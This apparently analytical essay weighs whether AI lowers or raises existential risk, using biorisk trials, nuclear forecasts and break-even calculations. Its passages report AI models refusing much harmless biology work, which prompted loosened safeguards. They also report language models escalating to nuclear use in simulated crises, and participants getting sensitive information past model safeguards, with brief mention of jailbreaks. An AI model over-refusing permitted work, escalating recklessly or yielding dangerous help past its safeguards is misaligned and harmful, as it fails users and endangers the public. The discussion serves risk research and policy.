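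AI's effects on pandemics and nuclear war could matter as much as losing control of AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest essay, put about half of the existential risk connected with AGI in scenarios where people keep control of it, including nuclear wars and pandemics that AI makes worse. That estimate comes from guesses fed into a scenario tree. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, 86% of the studies of existential risk are conceptual. Researchers have run experiments on whether AI helps beginners in biology, but there are only forecasts of how it affects the frequency of epidemics or wars, and many protective uses are supported only by arguments.

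### Whether AI helps beginners in biology

Making a dangerous pathogen takes both knowledge and practical skill. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, clearly supply knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

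People with access to such models also do much better on biology problems they work on at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants used either AI models or only the internet, and worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken without AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so practice in using them might raise beginners' scores further.

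Practical skill has proved harder for AI to supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks chosen to represent the work of making a virus. They had equipment and materials but no instruction. About half could use leading AI models from the summer of 2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

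With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

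One interpretation of the trial is that tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice, still protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had a workable plan and 12 of them carried it out, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate for carrying one out could have been as high as 41%. Many of the other 27 had received bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

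Others doubted the tacit-knowledge barrier on more general grounds. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that relying on it creates a false sense of security, and cited an extremist who had carried out difficult chemistry. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since about 6% of beginners finished the core tasks without instruction or AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be attackers would lack.

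Automation may eventually make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI plans experiments from requests written in plain language and runs the instruments. But people built and supplied the laboratory and dealt with some of its failures, and its designers did not test whether beginners could use it for dangerous work.

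### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the institute published in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Accidents counted as well as attacks. The median expert gave these answers:

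| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), but they are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safety training. Major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Several companies currently publish the weights of powerful models, and anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away.

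Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the participants' forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a second group, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The first group may have assumed that any AI able to pass the test would also be a great help in the laboratory.

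Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, 77 forecasters predicted that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the results. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

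So AI passed the tests sooner than forecasters had expected but helped people in the lab less than they had expected. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the second survey's first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The second group expected modest progress. The median forecaster thought that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The group's epidemic forecasts rose to 0.7% if a new trial found 25% of beginners succeeding with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the first result.

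### From epidemics to existential risk

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from an existential catastrophe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides figures for estimating how far. In its scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. The chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

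Dividing 12,000 by 0.85% gives about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic of this kind. Even if all the expected deaths came from epidemics that killed everyone, the extra risk of extinction would be at most 12,000 in 8.2 billion, or about 0.00015% a year. Compared with that maximum, the background risk of 0.1% a year in earlier examples is almost 700 times as large, and Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics over a century, about 0.03% a year, is 200 times as large.

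If Ord is even roughly right, most of the danger must come from something other than lone attackers with known viruses, such as groups or governments that might build pathogens worse than any in nature. So for existential risk, whether AI helps experts do something new matters more than whether it helps beginners.

AI companies now test for these abilities separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but, with some uncertainty, that it can't replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the next version on hard research problems. Graders thought that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days,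 up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, but doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Skilled people need less help than beginners to become dangerous, but no large laboratory trial has measured how much AI speeds up their work.

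The tests show how hard it is to separate dangerous help from useful help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. A model that could do this well would save time for both vaccine researchers and weapons researchers.

### Detection, vaccines and screening

AI could protect people at each stage of a pandemic by blocking orders for dangerous DNA, detecting outbreaks sooner or producing treatments faster, but these benefits are hard to measure. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes one AI system to screen orders for synthetic DNA and another to gather intelligence about epidemics. It also recommends making screening compulsory, because attackers could otherwise buy from a company that doesn't screen. Passing such a law might take years, even if the software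 is ready quickly.

Earlier detection can be very valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, starting the response 20 days earlier means facing one-sixteenth as many infections. But earlier detection of COVID-19 would have helped most Western governments little unless it had also made them act sooner. Automated systems picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, and these governments imposed strict measures only in March.

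Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, and AI can speed these up only to some extent. Moderna settled the vaccine's design within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later, so instant design would have saved only about two days. AI might help more by designing broad vaccines before an outbreak, so that trials could be finished in advance, but somebody would have to pay for vaccines against diseases that might never appear.

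The most useful AI for this work may be specialised biology tools rather than chatbots. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, reports that these tools still outperform large general models on specific tasks. Rules that cover only chatbots would therefore miss some of the most capable tools, whether people use them for protection or harm.

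Safeguards can also hinder protective research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because it had been refusing so much harmless work. The company continued to bar virology and toxicology, fields that anyone developing treatments for a new virus would need. Its answer, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), is to release one model in two forms, with strong safeguards for the public and fewer for biomedical researchers who pass its checks. This is a small case of differential technology development, since it tries to give defenders the technology first. It works only while attackers lack an equally good open-weight model.

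### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

In another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly up to 2045. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2045 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out in a pilot study of nuclear forecasting that such disagreement gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

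These figures can't be compared directly with the epidemic forecasts, because the nuclear threshold is 100 times as high. They aren't estimates of existential risk either, since a war could kill 10 million people and leave humanity's long-term prospects intact.

The participants also judged how much particular policies would lower the risk. Under one of these policies, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on a way to assess AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and would suspend its riskiest uses there.

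| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews to prevent mistaken or accidental use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All six general policies in the survey | 50% | 42% | | |

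In the survey, 78% of the experts thought that limits on AI in nuclear command would reduce the nuclear risk, and none thought they would increase it. This is the survey's clearest evidence on whether AI raises or lowers that risk. If the limits would cut the risk by 20%, the risk is 25% higher without them. But the experts gave the limits only a 20% chance of adoption, so the expected cut is about 4%. The median expert thought a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of adoption to 30%, which would raise the expected cut to 6%.

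### Warning, command and retaliation

The best technical case for AI in nuclear command is that it could prevent false alarms. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. A system that compared more kinds of data might not have raised it. But the risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders believed them more readily and became 20 times as likely to act on each one, the risk would double.

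The survey gives a rough idea of the risk that better warning could remove. The median expert saw a 1.3% chance that a state would launch a weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and would triple the forecast of catastrophe if that happened. Multiplying the two suggests that about 4% of the total risk involves a mistaken launch by 2030. If the rate stayed the same, the share would be around 15% by 2045. So even perfect warning would leave most of the risk in place, because most paths to catastrophe begin with a real conflict.

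AI could also help governments verify arms-control treaties, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared missiles. But it can verify only what governments have agreed to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and better image analysis would not by itself lead the two countries to agree on a new one.

If one side uses AI to plan and strike faster, its rival has less time to check a warning of attack and more reason to automate its own response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) observes that opportunities to build AI into nuclear command systems are growing and the barriers are falling. AI can also make errors that are hard to notice, and real nuclear attacks are too rare to provide much data for training or testing.

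AI might also threaten the forces that let a country strike back after an attack. Missile submarines deter attacks because nobody can find them all. If AI could track them by combining data from many sensors, their owner might fear losing them and decide to launch early in a crisis. Most of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues did not consider this important in the short run. If submarines became easier to detect by 2030, the median participant would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe, though some would have raised it and others lowered it.

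Conflict over AI itself may matter more. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25% and estimated that nuclear catastrophe would be about 2.3 times as likely if China invaded. Together, these estimates imply that more than half of the nuclear risk is in scenarios where China invades. If competition over AI raised the chance of invasion from 25% to 35%, the total risk would rise by about 17%, nearly as much as the experts expected limits on AI in nuclear command to reduce it. This calculation combines the medians of different answers and assumes that an invasion would cause the extra risk, but the forecasters may partly have meant that an invasion would be a sign of a more dangerous world.

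### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask AI for advice in a crisis. A good AI adviser could point out options they had missed or explain how the other side would probably see a move. Researchers have tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five language models play the governments of eight invented countries over 14 turns. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefields. Strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never gave in.

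Such results depend heavily on the game. The researchers choose the crisis, the possible actions and the instructions, and nobody dies when a model chooses to use nuclear weapons. Human players have also used nuclear weapons in war games much more readily than governments have in reality, so a rate of 95% shows that models are more aggressive than people only if people would escalate less in the same game. Real governments also have advisers, allies and voters to restrain them. The studies are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can be dangerous and hard to predict, but we can't infer much from them about how often a government using that advice would go to war.

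Governments can avoid this danger by keeping the decision for themselves. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover AI that filters warnings or recommends options, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust it.

### Whether attack or defence gains first

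In biology, AI probably helps attackers before it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one pathogen and one laboratory, and can use a new AI model on the day it comes out, while defenders have to run trials, build factories and reach billions of people. Defenders can still be ready first if they start early, because stockpiling protective equipment and passing laws on screening require no further progress in AI.

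A country can build up its own vaccines and disease surveillance whatever its rivals do. Screening and controls on open-weight AI models need wider cooperation, which the Forecasting Research Institute assumes in its scenario where the risk falls back to 0.4%.

It isn't even clear what counts as defence against nuclear weapons. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but may convince a rival that it could no longer retaliate, giving it a reason to build more weapons or launch sooner. Governments could reduce the risk on their own through better warning systems and stricter human control. Most other measures require their rivals' agreement, which AI research can't be relied on to produce. So a large advance in AI might eventually make pandemics much less dangerous while leaving nuclear risk unchanged or higher.

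### When a risk rises before it falls

If dangerous uses of AI arrive before protective ones, the risk of a pandemic will rise and then fall. Suppose AI raises a hazard rate by a proportion i for n years and afterwards keeps it below its original level by a proportion d. The extra risk from the dangerous years is then cancelled out after

n × (1 + i/d) years.

The table uses the proportions from the institute's forecasts, in which AI multiplied the risk by five (from 0.3% to 1.5%), or by four-thirds with safeguards (from 0.3% to 0.4%). The lengths of the dangerous period and the later reductions in risk are invented.

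| Risk in dangerous period | Length | Later reduction | Years until AI has lowered cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal | 10 years | 50% | 90 |
| 5 times normal | 10 years | 90% | 54 |
| 5 times normal | 5 years | 50% | 45 |
| 4/3 of normal | 10 years | 50% | 17 |

Cowen and his critics could therefore both be right about pandemics for most of a century. Good safeguards bring the break-even date forward much more than better protection later does, because they act when the risk is highest.

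The pattern also changes the case for speed. Take the first row of the table, and measure risk in years at the normal hazard rate:

| Change | Effect on cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| Danger and protection both come a year earlier | −0.5 |
| Only protection comes a year earlier | −4.5 |
| Only danger comes a year earlier | +4.0 |
| Safeguards limit the dangerous period to 4/3 of normal | −36.7 |

Getting both the dangerous abilities and the protection a year sooner lowers total risk slightly, however high the peak, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk. Getting only the protection a year sooner lowers total risk nine times as much, but getting only the dangerous abilities a year sooner raises it by eight times as much as getting both sooner lowers it.

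On the same numbers, postponing everything by a year adds as much risk as half a normal year, while shortening the dangerous period by a year removes as much as four and a half normal years. A year's delay therefore lowers total risk if governments use it to shorten the dangerous period by at least six weeks, for instance by passing a screening law or building vaccine factories.

The risk of nuclear war may never undergo the later fall. If governments never agreed on limits, the experts' estimate for AI in nuclear command would imply that AI permanently raises the nuclear hazard rate by 25%. In that case, bringing AI forward would only start the increase sooner. If AI also halved the existential risk from pandemics, it would lower the combined risk after the dangerous period only if the original pandemic risk was more than half the nuclear risk.

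## Whether current estimates make AI a net reducer of existential risk

The argument that AI lowers net existential risk needs four premises:

1. Humanity faces large existential risks from causes other than AI.
2. AI would remove much of that risk.
3. AI's own risk is smaller than the risk it would remove.
4. Waiting would not make AI safer fast enough to repay the delay.

If the first three claims are true, AI is better than no AI. The fourth is needed to show that AI soon is better than AI later. Cowen holds some version of all four, and each is open to a serious objection.

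### Objections to the premises

Cowen's column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, gives supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war as examples of existing dangers. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the existential risk over a century at 0.1% from nuclear war and about 0.01% from all natural causes together. An AI that removed every danger on Cowen's list would therefore raise total risk if its own risk were above 0.11%.

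The first premise is strong only if it counts risks from future technologies. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers also at 1 in 30. He gives 1 in 50 to a mixed group of other dangers, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists as dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. These figures have the least evidence behind them, and *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the one for engineered pandemics is too high. AI might also bring some of these technologies forward. If nanotechnology becomes dangerous only because AI invented it, AI's protection against it should not count as a reduction in net risk.

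Binder and McAleese share the second premise, at least for an AI that does what its makers intend. The premise is more plausible for pandemics than for war. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that deterrence will no longer hold by then. Deterrence could end because one country became able to disarm the others. That might make later wars less likely, but it would give the country's rivals a reason to attack first.

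For the third premise, Cowen says that AI is no more dangerous than many other existential risks. He points out that financial markets show no sign of impending doom, and that pessimists rarely bet on it even though they could profit from the turmoil beforehand. This is some evidence against a high risk in the next few years, but little against Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, which averages about 0.1% a year and would be too small to detect among ordinary price movements. Cowen also objects that little peer-reviewed research supports the pessimists, which is fair but applies equally to the claim that AI will protect humanity.

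On the fourth premise, Cowen compares AI to the printing press and electricity, and says even slowing those down would have been a mistake. Ord, whose estimates of the other risks are the most often cited, disagrees about AI and does not accept that it should come soon. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he called for a moratorium on superintelligence because humanity has established neither that it would be safe nor that anyone has the right to build it.

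### The main estimates

Two sets of estimates cover enough causes to test the argument. Ord published one in 2020, and the other comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Hadshar's summary, written with the tournament's organisers, compares the superforecasters' results with Ord's.

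| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Pandemics | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.004% | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Ord's definition is broader because it includes a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, and his estimates cover a period about 20 years longer. Both differences should make his figures higher, but they can hardly explain why his estimate for pandemics is almost 300 times the superforecasters'.

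Each expert figure for a single cause is the median among specialists in that field, while the 6% is the median among all the experts. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey on pathogens. Williams, who reported those results with the organisers, warns that these experts do not represent their field, partly because the organisers recruited through groups that work on existential risk. The superforecasters have a better record of accuracy, but that record comes from questions that resolved within about two years.

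Other estimates of AI risk range even more widely. Hadshar's comparison includes Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are old. Ord reviewed his own estimates in 2024 but gave no new figures. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Metaculus users update their forecasts continually, but they forecast a much less severe outcome, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In May 2023 they put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 38%, with AI responsible in 46% of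 cases. Shulman and Thornley report that by 2025 the chance was 33%, with engineered pathogens responsible in 23% of cases.

Only the estimates for natural causes are based on a long record. Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates are both below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit of about 0.011% a century.

### The estimates in the static break-even

The static break-even compares AI's own risk, p, with the other risks before and after AI, q and q'. To find q from Ord's figures, divide the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving AI:

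1 − q = (1 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.926,

so the other risks come to 7.4%. (Combining his separate estimates gives 8.7%, because he rounds them.) Even if AI removed all of these risks, its own risk could be no higher than 7.4%. Ord's estimate is 10%, so AI raises total risk over the century.

The superforecasters' figures give the opposite result. By their estimates, non-AI risks total 0.62% (1 − 0.9900/0.9962), more than the 0.38% from AI. AI would lower total risk if it removed at least 61% of the non-AI risk. The table shows the same calculation for the experts, and for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

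| Estimates | AI's risk | Other risks | Share of other risks AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 7.4% | Impossible |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.62% | 61% |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 3.1% | 97% |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 2.1% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Experts, a tenth of humanity dies | 12% | 9.1% | Impossible |

The case for AI as a protector looks strongest in the fourth row of the table. Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity at 4%, almost twice the figure for AI. But they think a nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, while an AI catastrophe might. AI could therefore make disasters less common and still raise the risk of extinction.

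Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the other risks as well as about AI. The superforecasters' estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and natural causes add up to only 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. If these were the only dangers, the non-AI risks would total 0.09%, and even eliminating them would not offset the 0.38% that AI adds. About 85% of the superforecasters' non-AI risk therefore comes from unnamed sources. More than half of Ord's non-AI risk is also unspecified, falling in his "unforeseen" and "other" groups. It is hard to judge whether AI would remove unspecified dangers.

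The result for Ord is also fragile. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If AI risk were 3.3% and the other risks stayed at 7.4%, AI would lower the total if it removed 43% of the other risks.

### Why the medians do not add up

The missing half of the superforecasters' total may not be a real danger, because the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each expect a 3% risk, but one attributes it all to AI, one to war and one to pandemics. The median for each cause is zero, but the median total is 3%. The medians for each cause can also add up to more than the median total. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to war and nothing to pandemics, a second does the reverse, and a third gives 2% to each. Both medians are 2%, which add up to 4%, but the median total is 2%.

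Participants in the tournament estimated total risk separately instead of adding up the causes, and fewer of them answered the survey that covered pathogens. Subtracting one median from another is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the other risks. A better method would be to run the break-even calculation on each person's own answers and count how many people's answers imply that AI lowers net risk.

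That method might show more agreement than the medians suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk. If one person's estimates are all ten times another's, the two disagree about how dangerous the world is but may agree about whether AI is more dangerous than everything else.

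Estimates also depend on the format of the question. In a survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less. An error that multiplied every answer by the same amount would hardly change whether AI's risk exceeds the others, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error for each cause.

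### Forecasts that already include AI

The break-even calculation requires an estimate of how large the other risks would be without AI, which neither Ord nor the tournament participants gave. Williams explains that the participants made all-things-considered forecasts, which account for everything else they expect to happen, including progress in AI. A forecaster who expects AI to cure most diseases will give a lower figure for pandemics, and one who expects it to help terrorists will give a higher figure. Either figure already includes part of AI's effect, so using it as q builds that effect into the calculation's starting point.

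The forecasts for AI have a similar problem, because they include futures in which advanced AI never arrives. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Since p should measure the risk of introducing AI, it is 20% on his figures.

We can avoid both problems by comparing total risks. The overall forecast averages over futures with and without advanced AI, so AI lowers total risk only if the total in futures with AI is below that average. Ord's average is 16.7%. With human-level AI, the total must be at least 20%, because AI alone contributes that much. Ord thinks the two kinds of future are equally likely, so the total without AI can be at most 13.3%. On his figures, AI therefore raises risk over the century, however much it reduces the other dangers.

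The superforecasters' apparent support for AI fails the same test. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 1%. Hadshar's table labels this as risk from AI, but the question asked only for the probability of human extinction. Total risk with AGI is therefore at least 1% if they meant extinction from AI, and exactly 1% if they meant extinction from any cause. Their overall forecast was also 1%, so AGI does not lower the total on either reading.

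AI experts' median answer to the same question was 6%, which again equals the overall forecast from experts of all kinds. These comparisons are rough because the groups only partly overlap and the figures are rounded. Futures with AGI might also differ from futures without it in ways that AGI did not cause. Still, the comparisons address Cowen's question more directly than the sums in the table do.

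The estimates also stop at 2100, which leaves out much of the good and harm AI might do later. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk given AGI rises from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project that brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a wider set of disasters that included the death of half of humanity, the groups' estimates over the next 1,000 years were 40% and 30%.

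The sceptics therefore did think AI was dangerous, but they thought most of the danger was more than 75 years away. Someone who uses their 0.1% as the risk from AI, and then credits AI with centuries of protection, is counting the risks over a shorter period than the benefits.

### One catastrophe under two headings

Double counting may already affect the tournament's figures. The biology experts estimated a much higher risk of extinction from pathogens than the superforecasters did, although the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route to extinction that those questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

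*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's estimate is also ambiguous, because he does not say exactly what "unaligned" AI includes. The term might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also cover systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner and systems that make nuclear war more likely as a side effect.

The 2023 contest essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, the risk of existential catastrophe is 5.7% through loss of control and 6.0% through all other routes, such as wars and pandemics that AI makes worse. On these figures, counting only loss of control would leave out about half of the risk from AI.

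Two people may agree about every possible future but disagree about whether AI lowers total existential risk, because they count different things as AI's risk. Suppose the other risks would come to 7.4% without AI, and AI would remove all of them. Someone who counts only loss of control would put AI's risk at 5.7% and conclude that AI lowers the total, while someone who counts both routes would put it at 11.7% and conclude that AI raises the total.

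The first calculation is wrong because it sets q', the risk of pandemics after AI, to zero. If pandemics that AI causes count as pandemics, q' has to include the 6.0%. Among the futures that escape loss of control, q' is 6.0/94.3, or 6.4%. The chance of survival is then 0.943 × 0.936, or 88.3%, and the total risk is again 11.7%. Putting pandemics under their own heading doesn't change the total, as long as every catastrophe is counted exactly once.

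The essay had to decide how to classify mixed cases. If a misaligned AI damaged people's judgment and this led to a nuclear war, the essay would count it as loss of control. Another author could put such cases in the other category without changing the total. The split also rests on guesses, so the near-equality of the two numbers means little. But no one could safely ignore the second route unless it were far smaller than the essay supposes.

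Risks that are listed separately can also affect each other. In Karger's project, the group worried about AI said that a war between major powers by 2030 would greatly change their estimates of AI risk, perhaps because governments at war would rush AI development. If so, preventing such a war would reduce the risks from both war and AI, but the reduction in AI risk would count in AI's favor only if AI had helped prevent the war.

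### What waiting would have to achieve

The estimates differ on whether AI is better than no AI this century, but they largely agree on when waiting is worthwhile. Under the timing rule, a year's delay lowers total risk if it cuts AI risk by more than (b − r)(1 − p), where b is the yearly background risk before AI and r is the yearly risk afterwards. The table assumes that AI would reduce r to zero, which is the assumption most favourable to speed. It spreads the other risks evenly over the years and uses the risk if human-level AI arrives for p.

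| Estimates | Background risk per year | AI risk if AI arrives | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Cut as a share of AI risk | Years until AI beats no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.077% | 20% | 0.062 points | 0.3% | 290 |
| Superforecasters | 0.008% | 1% | 0.008 points | 0.8% | 126 |
| Experts | 0.040% | 6% | 0.038 points | 0.6% | 154 |

In every row, delay is worthwhile if a year of extra work removes more than about 1% of the remaining AI risk. Accepting the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk gives no more reason to hurry than accepting Ord's high one, because the superforecasters also give a much lower estimate of the background risk that AI could reduce. Even if the background risk were five times as high as in the table, removing about 4% of the AI risk would be enough to justify a year's delay.

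The last column supports Cowen's claim over longer periods. If AI permanently removed all other existential risks, and nothing else would ever reduce them, building AI would be safer than not building it over any period longer than one to three centuries. This is a reason to build AI eventually, but it does not settle when to build it.

The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on whether waiting makes AI safer at all. Like Bostrom, Ord worries that computing power could build up during the wait. He told Wiblin that a moratorium could also provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the forbidden level and ready to race when the ban ended. But he thought a long moratorium could instead come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment. If computing power were the problem, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

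On Ord's figures, a ten-year moratorium would pay for itself if it lowered AI risk from 20% to below 19.4%.
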